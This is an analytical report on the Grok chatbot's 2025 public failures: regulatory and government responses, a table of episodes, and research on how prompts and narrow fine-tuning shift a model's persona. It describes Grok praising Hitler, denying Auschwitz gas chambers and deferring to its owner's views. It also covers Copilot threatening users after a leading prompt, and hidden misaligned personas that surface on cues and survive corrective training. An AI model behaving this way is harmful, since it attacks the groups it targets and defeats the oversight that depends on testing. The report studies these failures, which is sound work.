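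Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, examined both the Grok app and the public bot on X. Its review, *Grok and @grok on X*, criticised weak safeguards and inappropriate responses to dangerous, "edgy" or offensive content. The review assessed whether Grok is suitable for teenagers and also covered sexual material and mental-health risks, so its rating doesn't measure extremism specifically. However, it did examine the product that caused the trouble in 2025. Tests through the API or in a private chat can miss a fault that exists only in the bot on X, which is where xAI located the fault it found in July.

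## What governments, customers and X did

Unlike the researchers who had rated Grok poorly, governments could block its posts, penalise X for carrying them or decline to buy the product. Turkey acted within a day of the worst July replies. Poland and France acted more slowly, and American agencies had to decide whether to do business with xAI.

### The Turkish orders

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts. Turkish authorities had complained that the posts insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that the bot remained available in the country.

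Ankara's chief prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry under laws against insulting state figures and religious beliefs, which carry up to four years in prison, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group that monitors rights in Turkey. No outcome of that inquiry appears to be public. The court issued the blocking order under a different law, Article 8/A of the internet law, which allows blocking to protect life, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a survey by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), records that the order covered 50 posts. X deleted some of them and hid the rest from users in Turkey.

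A chatbot's rude remarks about the president do not obviously threaten national security. İFÖD thinks Turkish judges have stretched Article 8/A well beyond its purpose, partly because the Constitutional Court annulled a separate provision that politicians and businesses had used to protect their reputations. It counted 179 decisions under Article 8/A in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The 2025 decisions blocked 1,592 posts on X, so Grok's 50 were about 3% of the total. İFÖD campaigns against this kind of blocking, but its figures come from decisions it collected. Judging by these figures, the court seems to have treated Grok much as it treated human critics of the government. The order, which did not concern Grok's replies about Hitler, is therefore poor evidence that a regulator had examined Grok and found it dangerous.

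In September 2025 a Turkish court went further and ordered a ban on Grok's whole X account. The Turkish news site bianet noted that the ban would stop people in Turkey from tagging the bot but would not affect the version of Grok built into X. X did not carry out the order. According to İFÖD, it also ignored an order against the account of Ask Perplexity, a rival company's bot, which had not caused a comparable scandal. By then the Turkish authorities may have objected to AI accounts that answer political questions in public, whatever they had said in July.

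Later orders fit that reading. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes four further cases, the latest in August 2026. The posts concerned allegations about officials and institutions, including favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation and fake diplomas. Users ask Grok to summarise this sort of claim from the news. The article's count of 12 leaves out the 50 posts of July 2025. It also dates the first four blocked posts to February 2025, which looks doubtful because the @grok bot began answering tags a month later. The account ban was still unenforced when the article appeared.

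X's reasons for obeying the July order and ignoring the September one are unknown. Hiding 50 posts has almost no effect on a platform, but hiding the account would have removed a feature that X was promoting to every user.

### Poland's complaint and the Digital Services Act

Poland complained about Grok's abuse of Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received the letter and was taking it extremely seriously. He said X had a duty to assess and reduce any risks Grok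 posed to fundamental rights or through illegal content.

To prove a breach of that duty, the Commission would need to show that X had failed to identify a foreseeable risk or had done too little about it. Even a hundred insulting replies would not automatically breach the DSA.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) provides the best public evidence that X failed to assess Grok's risks. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Based on the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it, even though X might argue that Grok is a separate company's product. Her study is about sexualized images, but the omission would matter just as much to a complaint about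 the July replies.

When Vergnolle published her article in early December 2026, the Commission's investigation of Grok was still undecided. She treated it as a case about the sexualized images that users made with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026. She argued for starting there because child abuse images are the most clearly illegal, and a regulator unable to act on those could hardly be expected to act on more disputed material. The illegality of much of what Grok wrote in July 2025 is more disputed. Praise of Hitler is a crime in some member states, but insulting a prime minister is a much weaker basis for a European case.

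The Commission has fined X once under the DSA. It imposed a €120 million penalty in late 2025 because X's blue checkmarks misled users, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. The fine was not for Grok's replies. The investigation had lasted two years, so it began around the time xAI launched Grok, long before any of the replies this report covers. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case.

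*Soziale Medien*, an article on the German news site inSüdthüringen, lists only two other companies that the Commission has fined under the DSA, the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress. No fine so far has been for anything Grok wrote. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on Poland's letter. If it took as long over Grok as it did over the checkmarks, a decision on a complaint made in July 2025 would come in the second half of 2027.

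### The French inquiry

France has the clearest law to apply. Since 1990 it has been a crime there to deny the Nazi crimes against humanity judged at Nuremberg. When Grok claimed in French that the Auschwitz gas chambers were built for disinfection, prosecutors did not need to argue about systemic risk. They added the replies to an existing inquiry into X over the alleged abuse of its algorithms and alleged fraudulent handling of data.

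The effect of Grok's Holocaust denial on the French inquiry is hard to trace because the inquiry kept growing. On 2 January 2026 two members of parliament reported thousands of sexualized deepfakes, and prosecutors added them to the same case, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. A month later French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which draws on the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, lists Holocaust denial, the deepfakes and the promotion of far-right content among the subjects of the inquiry. The Holocaust replies were still part of the case in February, but nothing shows that prosecutors would have ordered the search because of them alone.

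Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked them to place xAI, its parent company, X Corp., Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, under formal investigation. This status means that judges see substantial evidence against a suspect. It can precede a trial but is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation.

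The request concerning Yaccarino can hardly rest on the Auschwitz replies, since she had left X four months before Grok posted them. Reuters described the whole case in terms of algorithms and data. The Holocaust denial seems to have become a smaller part of a larger prosecution, although its text may be the easiest to judge. The difficulty is that prosecutors would have to attribute a sentence generated by a model to a person or a company, and French courts do not seem to have ruled on that. As of late 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on the Auschwitz replies and no decision by the judges on the prosecutor's request.

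### American agencies and Congress

The US government dealt with Grok mainly as a buyer. On 14 July 2025, six days after the bot praised Hitler, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and Google received contracts with the same maximum, as OpenAI had in June. The department must have chosen xAI before 8 July, because such a contract takes more than a week to negotiate, but it evidently did not consider the posts a reason to wait.

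Wired reported in August that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, had been preparing to offer Grok across the government but dropped xAI after the July posts. On 5 August the GSA cleared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for federal buyers, but not Grok. It did not publicly explain the omission, so the link to the posts depends on Wired's reporting from inside the agency. This is the only known case of xAI losing a customer over the replies.

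xAI was off the list only briefly. Later in August, Wired published an internal email in which a senior GSA official told staff that the White House wanted xAI back on the list as soon as possible. On 25 September the GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered theirs for $1 per agency, and Google for 47 cents. At those prices xAI lost almost no revenue by arriving about seven weeks after its rivals, but it risked agencies settling on another company's product and later paying full price for it.

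Objections in Congress did not change either decision. Musk did not have to answer the senators' letter of 21 July. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question the Pentagon contract, citing Grok's antisemitic posts and Musk's influence in the administration. The department went on to expand its use of Grok, announcing in December that it would add the model to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Hegseth promoted the plan in January 2026, while governments abroad were opening inquiries into Grok's sexualized images.

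Agencies could have refused to buy Grok under an order against "woke AI" that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It told them to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Grok had looked up its owner's opinion before answering on Israel, which made it an obvious candidate for scrutiny under the neutrality test. No agency is known to have rejected it for that reason, and the White House's reported intervention at the GSA makes it unlikely that one would have tried.

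### Linda Yaccarino's resignation

Yaccarino announced on 9 July that she was stepping down after two years as X's chief executive. Many news reports also mentioned Grok's Hitler posts from the day before. In her statement, she thanked Musk and looked forward to X's "new chapter" with xAI, but did not mention Grok's replies.

The timing of Linda Yaccarino's resignation as X's chief executive suggests a link to Grok's replies, but there were other reasons to leave. Musk's merger of X with xAI in March had left her running one part of a larger company, and he had continued to announce product changes himself. Nothing public shows that she had any say over Grok's prompts. She may have decided to leave weeks before the posts, or they may have settled a decision she was already considering. Without an account from her or from X's records, there is not enough evidence to say that the replies led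 to her resignation.

### What the replies cost xAI

Very little of the harm to xAI and X can be measured. No regulator is known to have fined either company for the 2025 replies. Turkey's orders removed posts that mattered little to X. The GSA's reversal delayed sales at a nominal price, and the Pentagon contract went ahead.

Investors also kept backing xAI, which announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026. The next month, SpaceX bought the company in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. The funding round is better evidence of investor demand, since Musk controlled both parties to the merger and outside buyers did not set the price. But investors were paying for data centres and future models as well as the chatbot, and a high price doesn't show that the episodes had no effect on it.

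People on X also kept using the bot heavily, judging by Mei and colleagues' count for the last week of August 2025, seven weeks after the shutdown. There is no comparable count for June, and X had just opened the bot to more users, so new users could have hidden the loss of people who left because of the July posts.

Lost business customers would be even harder to detect, because companies that shared Willison's reluctance to build software on Grok had no reason to announce it. Monthly sales figures for each type of customer might show a dip if xAI published them.

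The largest penalties may still come from Paris, where a conviction could penalize both the companies and Musk personally. But the judges would also be ruling on algorithms, data and sexualized images, so it might be impossible to tell how much of any penalty was for the two days of Holocaust denial.

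## What the cases share, and what they show about a chatbot's character

Grok failed publicly at least seven times in 2025. That count treats the weekend before 8 July as a separate episode because xAI's explanation for 8 July doesn't cover that weekend. It excludes the August suspension because nothing shows that Grok's replies or instructions caused it.

| Episode | Trigger | Layer that changed | Duration | Who noticed | xAI's explanation | Remedy |
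|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Musk and Trump shielded | Questions about who spreads misinformation | System prompt | Unknown | X users | An employee's unapproved edit | Edit reverted |
| 14 May: "white genocide" | Unrelated questions to the @grok bot | System prompt | About 6 to 12 hours | X users and reporters | Unauthorized modification | Edit reversed; published prompts, review and monitoring promised |
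| 5 to 7 July: films and Hollywood | Leading posts and questions | Unknown; published prompts changed on 6 July | About 2 days | X users | None | None announced |
| 8 July: Steinberg, Hitler, "MechaHitler" | Hostile threads and leading questions, sometimes neither | The bot's prompt, through a code update | 16 hours | X users, then xAI | Retired instructions restored by mistake | Bot disabled, instructions deleted |
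| From 9 July: Grok 4's searches | Questions about its opinions or surname | No known edit; the model was new | Up to 6 days before the last prompt fix | X users | Model looked to its maker, or the web, for an answer | New prompt lines, model fix promised |
| November: praise of Musk | Mostly comparisons with Musk | Unknown; new model and prompt that week | A few days | X users | "Adversarial prompting" (Musk) | Posts deleted |
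| 17 November: Auschwitz, in French | Question under a Holocaust denier's post | Unknown | Reply up for about 2 days | X users and the Auschwitz Memorial | None | Reply disappeared |

People outside xAI seem to have noticed the replies first in every case. The company says it saw the 8 July replies that morning, but users in Poland had seen them hours earlier.

xAI gave a specific technical cause for only four of the seven. Three of those causes were text in a prompt, and the company edited prompts in response to all four. It doesn't follow that most of Grok's faults lay there. A prompt edit has a date and an author, and staff can undo it in minutes, so it is the kind of cause that a company can find and announce. A fault that came from months of training would leave much less to point at.

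### An order obeyed out of place

In May somebody at xAI instructed the @grok bot to raise a particular subject, and it did so under posts about baseball and puppies. Chatbots are commonly given hidden instructions. In 2023, according to 404 Media, Microsoft gave its chatbot Sydney rules about copyright, length and hurtful jokes. Riedl, the Georgia Tech computer scientist, told the site that models can react unpredictably to such instructions, especially when they conflict with other instructions from the company or the user.

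The May edit conflicted with what users had asked and with what the model would otherwise have written, and Grok often raised the subject without endorsing the claim. The edit changed Grok's topics much more than its conclusions. The February edit had a similar result, since Grok could still name Musk without the sources it had been told to ignore. Neither edit shows much about Grok's character. On 15 May Grok expressed doubts about the Holocaust death toll, which is the only sign of something wider, but it remains unclear whether the May edit was still in force then.

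### A matching instruction under hostile posts

The retired instruction to match a post's tone doesn't mention politics. A bot that follows it writes a cheerful reply to a post about gardening, but it writes like Andrew Torba's followers when it replies to his post. Someone who tested the instruction only on friendly questions would have found nothing wrong with it.

Two Polish replies suggest how quickly Grok changed. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, the transcript of a video by a nonprofit that promotes work on AI risk, compares what Grok wrote about Polish politics on Monday 7 July with what it wrote the next morning. On Monday it stated facts neutrally and avoided provocative language. On Tuesday it agreed, obscenely, with a user's abuse of the politician Roman Giertych. The code update went live at 8 AM Polish time, so people in Poland were the first to use the altered bot during the day.

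The two replies also give some evidence about the effect of the "politically incorrect" line. The line had been in the published prompts since about 1 AM on Monday in Poland, which was still Sunday in the US, and the Monday reply was neutral. One pair of replies proves little, because the Tuesday user may simply have been ruder, but it is consistent with xAI's claim that Monday night's update caused harm that the line added on Sunday had not.

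Grok's own posts then seem to have made things worse. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a user who asked whether the bot would rather be called MechaHitler or GigaJew. It chose MechaHitler, the reply got a great deal of attention, and Grok began using the name in other conversations. Early that day, according to 80,000 Hours, Grok praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. Users shared the praise. If Grok's live search favoured popular posts, it was finding its own praise of Hitler but few of its condemnations.

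Both accounts present this loop as plausible but not established. Understanding AI finds some support in the fact that the chatbot on xAI's website, which got no live reactions from X users, did not change in the same way. That evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to xAI, the website chatbot also never received the retired instructions, so the absence of either could explain its good behaviour.

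Some of the worst text can't have come from the instructions. When a user asked which god it would worship, Grok named Hitler and gave him titles including "the Man against time" and "both Sun and Lightning". Those phrases closely follow the dedication of *The Lightning and the Sun*, a 1958 book by Savitri Devi, who believed that Hitler was divine. Grok must have got them from its training or from a search, and the instructions could only have made it more likely to use them.

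### A model that looked itself up

When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, or what its surname was, it searched for the answer in its owner's posts and in other people's jokes about its predecessor. It was not replying in a hostile thread, and it had no known instruction to do this.

Understanding AI's history of chatbot personalities helps explain why there was a gap in Grok's character. A newly trained language model has no personality of its own. It continues whatever text it receives in the manner of that text's likely author. Developers then train it to play one character, usually a polite assistant. Early versions of that character had little detail, and OpenAI's first ChatGPT prompt did little more than introduce it as "Assistant", a large language model trained by OpenAI. Companies have since added traits, and Anthropic has a process that it calls character training. A model with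 a settled description of itself would tell a user that it has no surname, but Grok 4 searched for one.

This weakness wasn't unique to xAI. In February 2024 a Reddit user asked Microsoft's Copilot if he could still call it Copilot, saying he didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or being legally required to worship it. Copilot typically insisted on the new name and threatened users with pain and death when they pushed back. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days. That leading question gave Copilot its false identity, whereas Grok 4 found one itself when asked an innocent question.

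There is a more mundane explanation for at least one of the replies in which Grok seemed to confuse itself with Musk. Shortly after the bot answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote that he would bet money that its prompt contained, or had once contained, a line telling it to respond to issues as Musk would. A model given such an instruction might well write "I" when asked about Musk. No such line has turned up in the published prompts or among the retired instructions. If one existed, the Epstein reply has more in common with the May incident than with Grok 4's searches for Musk's views.

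The French replies about Auschwitz most resemble the July replies, because Grok again went along with a thread that an extremist had started. In the French case, though, nobody has found an instruction telling it to.

### The case that Grok's character was fragile

A chatbot's character is fragile if a small change in the text around the model produces a large change in its values, tone and self-description. On 8 July, all three changed in Grok within hours. xAI more or less conceded this about Grok's values, writing that the restored lines steered the bot "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" so that its replies would be engaging (statement reprinted in part in Willison, 2025). By that account, an instruction to be engaging was enough to outweigh whatever xAI had trained into the model about Nazism.

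Grok also went far beyond its instructions, since none of the retired lines mentions Jews or Hitler. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger Guive gives an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have wanted the result. He thinks of a chatbot's persona as a fictional character who is usually under-described, and he argues that a model fills the gaps with stereotypes. He once asked a model to play a character from a story he was writing, based on a 300-word description that mentioned she was half French. She brought up wine and cheese in her first reply. When he put the whole story into the prompt, the model played her well.

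The same thing can work in a company's favour. Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Guive finds that Claude's invented autobiographical details and taste in books suggest an idealised liberal office worker from Berkeley with a favourite café. He doubts that anybody at Anthropic chose the café. Training for a few traits also produced others that tend to accompany them in human writing.

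"Maximally based" and "not afraid to offend" also describe a person in a few words. Guive thinks that they suggest the crudest version of a far-right person who spends all day online, and that any competent novelist could have guessed what such a character would write about Hitler.

### Running the July instructions on another model

Guive tested this in what seems to be the only published attempt to run Grok's July instructions on another company's model. He used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from before Meta trained it to be an assistant. He gave it the prompt excerpt xAI had published, followed by sample dialogues he wrote from replies to Musk's June request for "divisive facts". To keep the model from drawing on what it had learned about Grok in training, he renamed the assistant "Grak" and the company "XYZAI". He reports that the model reproduced Grok's answers about Hitler,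 Cindy Steinberg and Will Stancil.

A commenter called Linch objected that those names still invite a parody of Grok. Guive then renamed the assistant Elvira, attributed it to "InfinityAI" and removed the line that referred to X. The model still produced the behaviour, but only after more tries. He concluded that parody might have contributed to his first result. He found this interesting because this copy of Llama dates from 2024, before any of Grok's scandals.

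His experiment supports xAI's account less than it appears to. He added the dialogues to imitate the effect of training Grok on replies to Musk's post, and nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained on those replies. He reports no run with the prompt alone, so his result can't separate the prompt's effect from that of the dialogues. Another commenter wrote that the system prompt alone had not reproduced the behaviour, but he didn't name the model and said he hadn't tried Guive's dialogues. A base model is also much easier to lead than Grok should have been, because it has had no training to refuse. Guive gives no counts, so it's unclear how many attempts he meant by "more tries".

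Still, a model from another company, trained before Musk asked anyone for divisive facts, could play something very like MechaHitler after reading a fairly short text. So xAI didn't need to create that persona in July, only to make it likely to appear.

### Research on how narrow changes spread

Researchers have studied how a small change can alter a model's whole persona, but most of their work concerns changes made in training, and xAI blamed a prompt for Grok's replies. The results apply directly to Grok only if xAI also changed the model itself in June or early July, which is possible but unproven.

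The line of research started in 2025 with *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Understanding AI reports that the group's leader, Owain Evans, had asked AI safety researchers beforehand to predict the results, and that few if any did.

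In the comparison runs, models trained on secure code did not start misbehaving, and neither, in the original tests, did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore seemed to depend on what the examples implied about whoever was writing them. The researchers hypothesized that a malicious character fits the insecure examples better than a helpful assistant does, so training on them teaches the model to play that character everywhere.

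OpenAI found some support for this in its own models. When its researchers repeated the experiment on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the model's written reasoning began to mention answering as a "bad boy persona". They also found a few internal patterns that appeared often in the corrupted models and rarely in ordinary ones, and called one of them a toxic persona. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they scored models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and checked samples by hand. Grok's outline of how Hitler would "eliminate the threat" meets that standard, but a conservative answer about taxes doesn't. The research is therefore relevant to Grok's replies on 8 July, but hardly at all to the political slant that *The New York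 Times* measured.

*Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), looked for similar patterns for traits including evil and sycophancy, and used them to track changes in a model's character during conversations and training.

Dubiński and colleagues' work comes closest to Grok's situation, because it combines training with cues in the prompt. They mixed insecure code with well-behaved chat data in various proportions and fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on the mixtures. They trained at least three copies of each model per mixture to allow for chance, then asked each copy the standard test questions 100 times each. With no system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

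The researchers next added a system prompt that asked for answers as a string in Python, the language of the coding data. The prompt asked for nothing harmful. When insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o's rate rose to 22.3% and GPT-4.1's to 31.2%. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

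A model can pass ordinary tests and still have a nasty persona that appears only when something in the conversation resembles the bad part of its training. If xAI had mixed some "divisive facts" into a large amount of ordinary data in June, a hostile thread or a line about offending the politically correct might have triggered that persona. xAI's account of the prompt and Musk's account of the model could then both be right.

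It would also make the repair less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues tried to correct models trained on insecure code by training them on up to 10,000 further examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. Nobody has evidence that xAI's training left such a trigger in Grok, and the researchers describe their own set-up as small and artificial.

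*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why narrow training makes a model's answers to some questions go badly wrong and hardly affects others. It found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. If the pattern holds for Grok, and if fine-tuning caused the slanted replies of 5 and 6 July, then the June model's internal activity should already have given some indication of which subjects would go wrong, though only xAI could check this.

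### Research on prompts and conversations

Fewer studies examine what text alone can do when the model's weights stay the same. Two that do are Guive's experiment and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which asks whether harmful examples in a model's context can make it misbehave on unrelated, harmless questions. According to the paper's full title, the effect depends on whether the model is given the harmful text as something to continue. The @grok bot's situation was close to this, because it read a series of posts in a thread and wrote the next one.

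In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers from a fellowship programme at Anthropic measured drift inside three models whose weights are public. They found an internal pattern that is strong when a model behaves like a standard assistant and weak when it slips into role-play or harmful answers. The pattern stayed strong when users asked for technical explanations or set clearly limited tasks. It weakened when they asked the model to reflect on its own nature, confided emotional distress or wanted writing in a particular voice. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the models went back to behaving like assistants.

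Several of the worst exchanges on 8 July were of the kinds that weakened it. People asked Grok what it would worship and which name it preferred, and in the fantasies about Will Stancil it spoke as a "hulking gay powerlifter".

The researchers also found that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. This fits Grok's inconsistency early on 8 July, when it praised Hitler in one reply and condemned him in the next. It fits less well with a steady slide into a Nazi persona over the day. If Grok did get worse, the more likely reason is that the posts reaching it got worse, partly because Grok had written some of them. Nobody has made these measurements on Grok.

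### Obedience is not drift

The simplest objection to calling Grok fragile is that it was following its instructions. xAI writes a system prompt to set the bot's manner, so a bot that follows the prompt is working as designed. Paying users could switch on an "Unhinged" mode that made Grok abusive, and few people would call that a breakdown of character.

Some experimental evidence supports treating a prompted persona and a trained one as different things. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire about moral values. Some of the models had been fine-tuned on insecure code, and others were playing one of eight toxic characters described in a prompt. The toxic characters scored low on care and fairness, and on average put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. None of them matched the profile of the models trained on insecure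 code. Models may not behave as their answers suggest, but the result is a reason not to read Grok's July replies as proof of the deeper kind of change.

The objection works very well for February and May, when Grok followed an order and kept most of its views, but only partly for July. Obeying the retired instructions would have made Grok blunt, sceptical and rude, and made it sound like whoever it was talking to, but it wouldn't have required Grok to keep bringing up Steinberg's surname.

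The objection does no work at all for Grok 4, because nobody is known to have told it to consult Musk.

Grok's quick recovery suggests that the model's default character was still intact, unless the bot came back on a new model. That is reassuring about the model, but less so about the bot people were talking to on X, whose character always depended on text that one code change could replace.

### Answers that resisted

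Parts of Grok's character held up under considerable pressure. In the *Times* test, Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left after xAI had moved most of its other answers to the right. On 14 May, Grok told one user that there was no credible evidence of white genocide. 80,000 Hours reports that on 8 July Grok at first refused to discuss sexual assault in connection with Stancil, and complied only after users reframed the request as a hypothetical. Even then, it sometimes interrupted its replies to write that rape is a serious crime.

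In much of the record, Grok's values seem to have held when someone asked directly for a judgement and failed when the user put the request in a story or a loaded question. The anime question that Migliarini and colleagues reprint, in which Grok sidestepped the antisemitic premise, fits this pattern. Grok's defence of "every damn time" doesn't, because Grok was explaining the phrase to users who had asked directly what it meant.

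Musk complained that it was hard to avoid both a woke chatbot and MechaHitler. If he was describing what he saw, the model stayed roughly where it was when he pushed it a little to the right, then jumped to a caricature. A fully malleable character would have moved a little. Guive thinks Musk was working along a single line between two stereotypes, while human culture contains a vast number of other characters that a company could write in detail and train for. That would take far more work than writing a system prompt, and Guive compares it to writing a season of prestige television.

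### The company's controls

One could also blame xAI rather than the model's character. Solomon Messing of New York University, who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he would try to prevent hateful replies during post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Failing that, he would use a separate model to catch hate speech in the output. He said that relying on a single prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

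Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a prompt, but he spoke before xAI published the retired instructions, so he was judging only the "politically incorrect" line. Riedl had made a similar point about testing in May, telling 404 Media that if a hidden instruction was to blame, xAI had not tested it enough before releasing it.

In a video, 80,000 Hours reports that, as far as its presenter could tell, xAI had two dedicated safety researchers and had published no safety research at the time of the July posts. It also infers from Musk's posts that the company released Grok 4 within about a week of its final training run. The video argues for worrying about AI and wrongly states that xAI never explained Grok's searches for Musk's views, so its staffing figure needs confirmation. The episodes themselves are better evidence about xAI's safety practices, because two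 edits got past the company's review and the monitoring it promised in May did not catch the July fault for hours.

Better controls would have shortened most of these episodes whatever the model was like, but the model would still have mattered. Grok still came last in the Anti-Defamation League's tests after the July fixes, although the scores don't show whether the weakness came from its training or from instructions that xAI had left in place.

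Carelessness at one company may not explain everything, because Microsoft's chatbots have failed too. Its Tay chatbot, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, also ended up producing racism and Holocaust denial, and by 80,000 Hours' count it too lasted 16 hours. Tay predates large language models, so its fault was technically different from Grok's. The faults in Sydney and Copilot were more like Grok's, and Microsoft had many more people than xAI to check them.

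Messing told Engadget that he expected something like the July episode to happen again. Four months later Grok posted its replies about the Auschwitz gas chambers.
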